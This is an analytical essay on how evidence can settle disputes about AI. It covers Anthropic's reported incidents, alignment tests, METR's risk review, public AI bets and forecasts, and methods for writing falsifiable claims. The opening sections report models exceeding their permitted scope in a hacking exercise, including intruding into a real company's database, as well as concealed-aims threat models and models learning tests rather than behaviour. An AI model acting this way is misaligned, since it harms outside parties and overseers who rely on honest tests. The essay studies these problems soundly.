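Pessimists can point out that capable models pursued a narrow task at other people's expense, and that Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. A safe model and a reckless one could both have passed the earlier tests, so passing them was poor evidence that a model lacked this flaw.

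Optimists can reply that Anthropic found no sign that the models had aims beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done. That is evidence against a treacherous turn. Suppose an openly reckless model would behave like this in 30% of such situations, and a model carefully concealing its aims in 5%. The incidents would then favour recklessness over concealment by 6 to 1, though they also favour concealment over safety. This is only partly reassuring, because a reckless model can still do a great deal of damage.

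The small number of incidents is also weak evidence for optimism. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as bad as the four it disclosed, but most of that work presumably gave a model no opportunity to attack anyone outside. Nine runs out of 43 is a better guide to how often Mythos 5 misbehaved when it had the opportunity, though only for that kind of test.

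Newer models may be safer. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rate is encouraging, but the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The test doesn't show whether they would call a real network a simulation as readily, and Anthropic is cautious about the result for this reason.

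### Training on the test

A better score can also mean that a model has learned the test. For *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and measured how often the models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on similar dilemmas improved its score on the test, but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma itself. Training on documents about how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

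If a safe model has a 99% chance of passing each test and an unsafe model has a 60% chance, five passes are evidence that a model is safe. They no longer are if training on cases similar to the tests raises the unsafe model's chance to 99% too. A developer's claim to have fixed a problem is therefore much stronger if the tests differ from the training. Anthropic used such a test when it investigated biased reasoning, and found that more alignment training reduced the bias.

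Pessimists warn that training a model to appear pleasing may produce little more than the appearance, and the failure to carry over to the audits fits that warning. The success with ethical advice fits the optimists' view that good behaviour can generalise. The study cannot settle what would happen with a superintelligence, but both camps could make predictions about the next such experiment, such as whether the benefit of advice training persists in more capable models.

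### Low risk for want of ability

A model can also be low-risk because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

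The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during that process.

Their reasoning gives optimists less support than the words "low risk" suggest. Bostrom's concealing AI would also be low-risk while it was weak, so the conclusion is compatible with both safe aims and hidden, unsafe ones. The conclusion also holds only while models' abilities are limited. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already gave limited ability as one reason for agreeing with an earlier assessment. Each new generation of models must be checked again, and eventually the reassurance will have to come from evidence about what the models are trying to do or how well people can stop them.

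### Three kinds of evidence

Gupta and colleagues propose that researchers state which of three kinds of evidence they have:

- **Behavioural evidence** shows what a model does, and how often, in a specified setting and under a specified method of scoring.
- **Functional evidence** shows that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic conditions, for example that a model's false statements actually mislead people.
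- **Causal evidence** shows why the behaviour happens. It requires researchers to change the suspected cause and rule out other explanations.

One of their examples of causal evidence comes from Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity that appeared when models refused harmful requests. When they removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing, but their general abilities hardly changed. The researchers had therefore shown that the pattern helped cause the refusals, and had ruled out general damage to the models as the explanation.

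Researchers can establish a narrow cause without showing any wider harm, so they don't have to collect the kinds of evidence in a fixed order. The evidence should match the claim. Gupta and colleagues think readers often take words such as "deception" and "self-preservation" as claims about causes when the researchers have measured only behaviour.

Anthropic's incidents illustrate the difference. The records show what Mythos 5 did, and the intrusion into a real company's database shows that its behaviour mattered. The experiments with reminders and edited records provide causal evidence about what would have stopped the model. The claim that it privately doubted its own story is much less secure. That claim depends partly on tools for reading internal activity, which can produce false explanations, and Anthropic calls that evidence weak. By the same standard, a developer cannot use a list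 of passed tests to establish that "Claude behaves well because it cares about people", since this is a claim about causes.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people have demanded better evidence as a way to delay regulating tobacco, fossil fuels and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they argue that behavioural evidence is already enough to justify monitoring, further investigation, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They would want functional evidence to strengthen the case for restricting a model's release, and causal evidence before relying on its safety in unfamiliar conditions. They think people may sometimes have to act on uncertain evidence, but should not describe it as settled.

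This is a good answer for cheap precautions, but it is less complete for expensive ones, such as withdrawing a profitable model, because waiting for functional evidence may mean waiting for someone to be harmed. Gupta and colleagues do allow the standard to vary with how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If missing a real danger would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a precaution that would prevent the harm is worth taking whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. A regulator could then restrict a model while openly saying that it was probably safe.

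## What have bets, forecasts and joint studies between opponents settled?

Anyone who bets on a claim about AI has to say beforehand what would count as losing. People with opposed views have made many such bets since 2021, and several have been decided. Others have published forecasts with specific dates, or worked with their opponents to look for the source of their disagreement.

### A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad

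In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, looked for a near-term question to bet on. Christiano expects AI to transform the economy visibly before it becomes dangerous, while Yudkowsky thinks life may look fairly ordinary until it ends abruptly. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, by 2025.

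*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* describes a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within four years. Christiano gave gold a probability of 8%, and gave 4% to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave gold at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked credit instead of money. Gold would favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 (0.16 ÷ 0.08), and four years without it would favour Christiano by about 1.1 to 1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84).

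In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that their experimental language models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A reader of Christiano's post reports that the prediction market on the bet then resolved in Yudkowsky's favour and that Christiano confirmed the result. Neither company had released its model, but Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he was predicting the technical capability, whether or not anyone published the system.

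Christiano's prediction about the hardest problem narrowly held. *Hurtling through 2026* mentions that all the models failed problem 6 in 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved problem 6 in 2024, but Christiano's definition treated problem 3 as the hardest that year, because he had written an exception for contests where problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

The medal also depended partly on luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Christiano had foreseen that luck could matter, because he thought at least one of the four contests might well contain problems that suited machines.

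### Why a 2-to-1 result changes so little

An observer who thought the two men equally likely to have the better theory could move to 67% for Yudkowsky's, but only if their percentages followed from their theories. Christiano called his forecast a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Suppose there was a one in four chance that the percentages reflected the theories, and that otherwise both men were guessing and gold was 12% likely whichever theory was better. Gold then had a probability of 13% if Yudkowsky's theory was better and 11% if Christiano's was, so the observer should move only to 54%.

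Christiano originally wrote that Yudkowsky should get twice his weight after a win, but moved this to a footnote when a reader objected that neither had spent much effort on the question. Both had also thought gold unlikely. Another reader had given it a 30% chance, and so gained nearly as much on Yudkowsky as Yudkowsky did on Christiano.

The result did matter for some larger questions. Christiano had said that gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff" (a very abrupt rise in AI's power) from 30% to 50%. Each change would roughly double the odds. But he had also listed questions for which it would be weak evidence, including whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving. Those questions were closer to what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about, and the two had looked for a bet on them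 without finding one.

### Five pictures and a premature victory

In June 2022, image generators often drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander thought ordinary progress would fix this. A commenter called Vitor thought truly solving it might require general intelligence, and the two bet $100.

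Alexander gives the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, the two bettors would give the best available model five prompts and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". Gwern Branwen would rule on any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had already succeeded. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted a robot in a hat as a farmer. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only one of the three, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

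| Date | Model | Prompts judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander), 4 (another writer) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

The fourth row includes a score from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, which scored more generously than Alexander did. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen complained that most of the "red" basketballs looked orange. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) records a community forecast of 90% that a model would satisfy Chen by the end of 2023, but none did.

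GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try, and Branwen agreed that Alexander had won. Vitor conceded too, but Alexander reported in *Open Thread 390* that Vitor had complained that Alexander adjusted the terms, claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander admitted that this was bad behaviour and apologised.

The bet's terms were more lenient than they sound. A model that gets a prompt right in only 10% of images has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten images (1 − 0.9^10). If the five prompts are independent, that model has about a 77% chance of succeeding on three or more and winning the bet. GPT-4o was far better than that and did not need the lenient terms to win, but Imagen would have needed them to win in 2022.

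Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted that Alexander had won but accused him of a motte and bailey, in which he implied that AI had mastered composition in general but could defend only the claim that it had succeeded on five prompts that had been public for years. In less than an hour, Marcus found half a dozen prompts that GPT-4o got wrong, including one with a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. Alexander replied that GPT-4o did just as well on new prompts of the original difficulty. That is a good answer to the suspicion that developers had trained it on the old ones, but it doesn't show mastery of composition, and Alexander himself had published a harder prompt that the model failed.

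Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Based on his own search, "easy" could be defined as finding six clear failures within an hour.

### Gary Marcus's wagers

Marcus has offered larger bets that nobody accepted. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his expectations for AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In 2024 Musk guessed, wrongly, that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake.

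The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did accept a bet with Marcus. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by then. Some are things many adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Others include writing a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines, writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. A panel of judges with broad discretion will decide the outcome.

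Marcus staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. If the money were all that mattered, Brundage should have accepted only if he thought his chance of winning was above 20/22, or about 91%. That is a lot of confidence for a bet he wins only if at least eight of ten tasks are done. If the tasks were independent and each 90% likely, he would have a 93% chance of winning, but at 80% each it would be only 68%. However, both men promised to donate their stakes whoever won, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. They also warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

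Almost two years ago, shortly after the bet began, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The bet remains open. In remarks on OpenAI's Astra, copied in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The computer-checked proofs of late 2026 cast doubt on that assessment. They could count as the Nobel-calibre discovery if the judges accept mathematics and find that people contributed little, and they make the task of translating proofs look achievable.

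Brundage wins if AI succeeds at eight of the ten tasks, so if the judges reject its books and screenplays, it must succeed at all the others. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Only seven would not be strong evidence against it, because hardly any person could do all ten.

### Two bets on the economy

Some people accept that AI is becoming more capable but doubt that this will transform the economy. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a wager on that question from August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks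 even on average if its chance of winning is 20%.

MacAskill's and Moll's sides agreed to measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. They also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. But a win for Moll's side might be only weak evidence for its view. If MacAskill's side gave the required growth a 30% chance and Moll's gave it 5%, its absence would favour Moll's side by less than 1.4 to 1, while its arrival would favour MacAskill's by 6 to 1.

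Another bet concerned whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the person predicting a crash staked $5,000 against $25,000. A crash meant at least two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, and quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion at the chipmaker Nvidia. That person has almost certainly lost. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July. The result doesn't show whether investors paid too much for AI companies' shares, because a fall in share prices would not have met any of the criteria.

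### Who expected too little?

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

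The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in 2025, when it scored a tournament it had held in 2022. On average, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning IMO gold by 2025 and experts had given it 8.6%, so Christiano's 8% was not unusual.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression. Of its five settled forecasts, only the one about IMO gold came true. The other four all predicted more than happened, including Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would become obsolete. But the site collects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be bold, and five are too few to say much about forecasters in general. Several of the failed forecasts also concern jobs, which may change more slowly than test scores.

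There are more of Todd's forecasts, but they are not independent. A single unexpected advance in training could raise scores on many tests, and every forecast of those scores could then be wrong for the same reason. His results are good evidence about those 18 months, but weaker evidence that the same groups will underestimate progress over the next 18. The failed 90% forecast about pictures shows that forecasters can also expect too much.

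### Conceding early, and changing one's mind

In 2022, Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* with a third author, offered a bet on AI progress. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would occur before 2026. The list included scoring above 80% on every part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a training run using a billion dollars' worth of computing. Barnett conceded in 2023. He had not yet lost, but he thought he very probably would, and that winning on a technicality would not be interesting. He did not ask Besiroglu to concede with him.

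Another sceptic, who had suspected that much of the recent progress was illusory, lost a bet about METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. After seeing the score for Claude Opus 4.6, the sceptic wrote that very short timelines now seemed more likely than not, but that METR's measure was not the main reason.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind without a bet. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That speed is well documented, but it is less certain that AI research will follow the same path, because a computer can check a proof with little computation,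 whereas testing an idea for training a large model may take weeks and a great deal of computation.

Ege Erdil, third author of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published that same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Patel's and Erdil's forecasts concern different events, so even a clear outcome in 2029 might not show who was right, and they would need to put probabilities on the same question to find out.

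### An adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 22 participants were a concerned group of experts in relevant fields and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters. At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other, and Koçak and colleagues also remark that months of structured discussion had brought little convergence.

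Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change what they believed about the main issue. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants' answers implied that learning the result would narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

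The small figure is unsurprising because both groups' estimates should already have allowed for the possible results. Each group could therefore expect the other to change its estimate, but not expect to change its own. Even the sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% in the concerned group. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

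When the institute later scored its 2022 tournament, it found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the scores don't help to decide whom to trust about long-term risk. In 2025 it started a panel of experts who make repeated forecasts over three years, which should leave a record of when they change their minds.

Opponents can agree on more when they don't have to agree on the probability of disaster. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, and *AI as Normal Technology* is a case for expecting AI to spread gradually over decades. In late 2025 the two teams published a joint essay. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI would soon master most existing benchmarks, and that AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They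 still disagreed about whether such AI would arrive soon.

Disputes about existential risk seem unusually hard to settle through bets, forecasts or joint studies. When Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions from podcast guests with pessimistic ones, the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships.

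### Disasters and unpaid bets

Christiano, Vitor and Barnett all conceded bets on what AI would be able to do by a certain date. Such questions suit betting because they are usually settled within a few years and both sides can see the result, but a bet on extinction has neither advantage. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano's view made it more likely than his own did that, before the world ended, the world economy would double within a four-year period. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but could not find satisfactory terms, because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

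One way to bet on the end of the world is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. We can infer little about Yudkowsky's beliefs from these terms, because the chance of doom at which he would break even depends on what he could earn on the $100. Ignoring inflation, that chance is 50% if he kept the money in cash. If he could invest it at 5% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $189 by 2030, and he would break even at a 6% chance of doom.

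Long bets on growth have a related problem, since winning money is worth less to someone already made rich by explosive growth. Traders on prediction markets also dislike tying up money for years, so prices on distant events may reflect that reluctance as well as traders' beliefs.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to test even if people survive to score them. If the concerned group in the institute's study spread its 20% risk evenly over the years to 2100, it would put the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in the next ten years at about 97%, while the sceptics would put it at nearly 100%. Ten safe years would favour the sceptics by about 1.03 to 1, which is less support than Christiano would have gained if no AI had won a gold medal.

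## How can a claim about AI be written so that evidence can decide it?

Unlike people who bet, those who make claims about AI in essays, papers and product announcements rarely say what would prove them wrong. A few more sentences would often be enough, and they can write them in five steps:

1. Name the rival claim.
2. Find an observation that is much more probable under one claim than under the other.
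3. Fix the system, task, conditions, threshold, date and judge.
4. List the auxiliary assumptions and test them separately.
5. Write down beforehand what each side will conclude from each possible result.

### The steps applied to one claim

Suppose a doctor says language models can't diagnose rare diseases, and a model then gets 45% of cases right. Whether that result supports the doctor depends on the rival claim. If the rival claim is that models do as well as specialists, and specialists get 60% right, the result is evidence for the doctor. It is evidence against the doctor if the rival claim is that models do better than family doctors, and family doctors get 15% right.

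The rival claim can also be too weak. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, discusses the example of someone who sees one white swan. This refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it favours the claim that 90% of swans are white by an infinite factor over that rival. But it is very little evidence that the figure is 90% rather than 30%. The doctor can avoid this problem by dividing all the possible results between the two claims. The doctor's claim is then that a model will get fewer than half of the cases right, and the rival claim is that it will get half or more right.

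The next step is to find a test on which the two sides expect different results. Suppose a model would pass a test on common diseases with probability 0.9 if the rival is right and 0.8 if the doctor is right, and a test on rare diseases with probability 0.7 if the rival is right and 0.2 if the doctor is right. Statisticians compare tests by expected information gain, the average amount by which a result reduces uncertainty. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For an observer who thinks the two sides equally likely to be right, the gain is about 0.014 bits for the common diseases and 0.19 bits for the rare ones, so the test on rare diseases is about 13 times as informative. *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) describes software that finds where rival psychological theories make different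 predictions and runs the experiment with the highest expected information gain.

The doctor can now fill in the details. On 31 March 2027, a named version of a named model, with reasoning on and no web search, will read 200 reports, all published in journals in the previous month, of diseases that affect fewer than one person in 2,000. The model will put the right diagnosis first in fewer than half of them. Two specialists who don't know where the answers came from will mark them, and a third will settle any disagreement. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so both sides should agree to treat a score in that range as a draw.

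This test still depends on assumptions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) writes the reasoning in such tests as *M(F)* ∧ *A* → *I*, which means that a model's score and a set of assumptions together imply the conclusion. The doctor assumes that the reports contain enough information for a diagnosis and that the model did not see the cases in training. Specialists can check the first assumption by trying the cases themselves, and the reports' publication dates make the second likely. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, the doctor should narrow the conclusion.

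Finally, the two sides write down what they will conclude from the result. The doctor might agree to withdraw the claim if the model scores above 57%, and the doctor's opponent might agree to stop recommending that model for rare diseases if it scores below 43%. They should also list the faults that would void the test, such as a report that names the disease in its title, so that the losing side cannot raise a new fault afterward. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study in cognitive science, has a plan of this kind, which sets out how the hypothesis could fail and which further checks the researchers would make "without being allowed to rescue it".

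### What makes a test severe

A result can agree with a claim without being much evidence for it. Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022), in *The Safe, the Sensitive, and the Severely Tested*, imagine a maths exam that gives full marks to anyone who writes their name on the front. Full marks would agree with the claim that a student is good at maths, but a student who is bad at maths would get them too.

Mayo counts a result as evidence for a claim only if the result agrees with the claim and the claim would very probably have done worse on the test if it were false. A test that meets the second condition is called severe.

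Suppose someone claims that a model can solve school algebra problems it has not seen before, and the model scores 92% on a set that has been online for years. The probability of a score that high is perhaps 0.9 if the claim is true, but it might still be 0.8 if the claim is false and the model has memorised the published answers, so the score favours the claim by only about 1.1 to 1. Now suppose a teacher writes 200 new problems of the same difficulty and the model scores 92% again. The probability of that score is still perhaps 0.9 if the claim is true, but it might be only 0.01 if the model relied on memorised answers, so this result favours the claim by 90 to 1.

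A severe test has to be able to expose every serious way the claim could be false. A high likelihood ratio is not enough to make a test severe, because it compares the claim with only one rival. The teacher's new problems rule out memorised answers, but if they are multiple-choice and the right option is usually the longest, a model could do well without doing any algebra.

Severity also depends on how many attempts someone made. If a useless prompt has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, a person who tries 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.95^20). Viewed alone, that pass looks as impressive as it would if it were the only attempt, and Mayo considers this a serious fault in tests that rely only on likelihood ratios. A Bayesian has a good answer, which is to calculate the probability of all 20 results together, but readers can do this only if they know about the other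 19.

### Three slogans written out in full

The table restates three slogans as claims that evidence could show to be wrong. The probabilities are illustrations, and people in a real dispute would have to supply their own.

| Slogan | Rewritten claim | Probability if the slogan's defender is right | Probability if the rival is right | If it comes true | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Scale will fix it" | With ten times the computation, and the same data mixture and methods, a model will invent at most 2% of its references, down from 8% | 0.7 | 0.1 | Favours the defender by 7 to 1 | Favours the rival by 3 to 1 |
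| "It is only pattern matching" | A named model will score at least 20 points lower on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones that need the same steps | 0.75 | 0.15 | Favours the defender by 5 to 1 | Favours the rival by 3.4 to 1 |
| "You have not found the right prompt" | Using prompts alone, two engineers will raise a named model's score from 20% to at least 60% within 40 hours | 0.6 | 0.05 | Favours the defender by 12 to 1 | Favours the rival by 2.4 to 1 |

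The rival to the claim about scale is that models invent references because of how developers train them, and that more computation alone won't stop it. A model that gave no references would invent none, so the test should require three references for each of 1,000 new questions. A librarian can check whether each reference exists. Isolating the effect of scale requires holding the data and methods fixed, which only a developer can do. An outsider could instead predict how the best public model will perform at the end of 2027, but a successful prediction would show that the problem had been fixed without showing that scale had fixed it.

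The alternative to "only pattern matching" is that the model has learned methods that also work on unfamiliar problems. The hard part of this test is making the familiar and unfamiliar problems equally difficult. One check is to teach people both kinds and compare their scores. If their scores also fall by 20 points, the unfamiliar problems are simply harder.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, ran related preregistered tests of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in imaginary worlds with different laws of physics. In one world, force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. The models had to read everyday descriptions of what happens there, work out the rules, state them precisely and predict new cases. In that world, 6 of 15 runs passed every required stage, as did 6 of 15 in a world that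 follows Aristotle's mechanics and none of 15 in a more complicated invented world. In the most complicated world, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got its size wrong because they slipped back into real physics.

This is further evidence that familiar facts interfere with reasoning. But to test the claim in the table, we would also need the models' pass rate on matched problems in real physics, because the stages might be hard in any world. Zhang also asked the models to review their own work, which tests the narrower claim that models match patterns without being able to notice their mistakes. In each world, when a run contained an earlier error, the model's review reported no errors at least two-thirds of the time. That supports the sceptics, at least for these three models and this kind of task.

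The rival to the claim about prompts is that the model lacks the ability. The engineers should develop their prompt on 50 practice problems, and a judge should then score it once on 100 others. The rival claim still gives success a 5% probability, in case part of the solution slips into the prompt. An enthusiast who thinks 40 hours is too short should say so before the test. If the enthusiast gives success within 40 hours a probability of only 20%, failure would favour the rival by just 1.2 to 1, and allowing more time would make a better test.

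### A pessimist's claim and an optimist's claim

A claim about risk can take the form that Gupta and colleagues give for behavioural evidence, with a stated setting, evaluator and rate. A pessimist could write:

> If a model scores at least 10 points higher than its predecessor on the Epoch Capabilities Index and both have had the same alignment training, the newer model will take severely harmful actions at least twice as often as its predecessor in 3,000 runs of tests unlike anything in that training.

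Suppose the pessimist gives this a probability of 0.5 and an optimist gives it 0.1. If it happens, it favours the pessimist by 5 to 1, and if not, the optimist by 1.8 to 1. The optimist could write:

> When outside testers find that a model takes a named kind of severely harmful action in at least 1% of runs, its developer will cut the rate to a tenth of what they found within a year, as measured by the same testers on new tests. The rate will stay that low for two more generations of models.

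If the optimist gives this a probability of 0.8 and the pessimist gives it 0.3, success favours the optimist by 2.7 to 1 and failure favours the pessimist by 3.5 to 1. The testers need many runs because the actions are rare. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs on average has a 74% chance of completing 300 runs without misbehaving, but a 5% chance of completing 3,000.

Both claims could come true if each new generation behaves worse at first and its developer then repairs it. The two sides would have learned that repairs work but arrive late, which matters a great deal if a flaw could do irreversible harm before the repair.

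Neither claim is about extinction, so each side should also say how the results would change its estimate of that risk. If a pessimist would stay at 90% whatever the result, the optimist should ask for a different test. The pessimist might explain a good result by saying the model recognised it was being tested. Gupta and colleagues recommend treating such explanations as hypotheses that need independent evidence, and saying what would refute them.

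### Preregistration

To preregister a study, researchers file a reliably dated record of their hypotheses, measurements and planned analysis before they collect any data. This makes it harder to p-hack, or try different analyses until one gives the desired result. Preregistration protects less against this in studies of language models, because researchers can run a released model many times and then register a plan that is sure to work.

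*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering a study's plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. In one task, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, when presumably none had. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and the later day was correct about half the time. The researchers counted a false result, or hack, whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. The next model released did not repeat the false result in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries.

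Luck probably explains some of the hacks in the diary task, since a fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time. Lucky results would tend to vanish in any new test, even one on the same model with new diaries. But waiting to test on a new model has little downside. When Thomas and colleagues simulated real effects, a test on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat test on the same model, and the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

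Some researchers use the word "preregistered" loosely. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses it for a prediction that the researchers wrote to a dated file in their own records, not to an outside registry. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) also dates its plan only in a private repository, but it gives the plan's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. A hash published before the experiment proves that the plan already existed, but if the hash first appears with the results, readers have to trust the researchers about the date.

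*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, is a good example to follow. Before scoring its final test, the study set 13 expected outcomes with numerical limits and, for each one, wrote the text it would publish if it failed. Nine came out as specified. Readers can see which four did not, and can give the nine more credit because they could have failed too.

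*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) objects that preregistration doesn't help readers judge how severe a test was if researchers may depart from the plan. Departures are common. In their audit of outdated models in published studies, Gringras and Salahshoor replaced the model they had registered for extracting data, used a language model to help settle disagreements that were supposed to go to a third reviewer, and left out several planned analyses. A plan with exceptions is no guarantee, as the objection implies, but Gringras and Salahshoor published a list of the main changes and reported that one of their registered hypotheses had failed. Without the plan, readers would not know which results to treat with more caution.

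### Does the test measure what it names?

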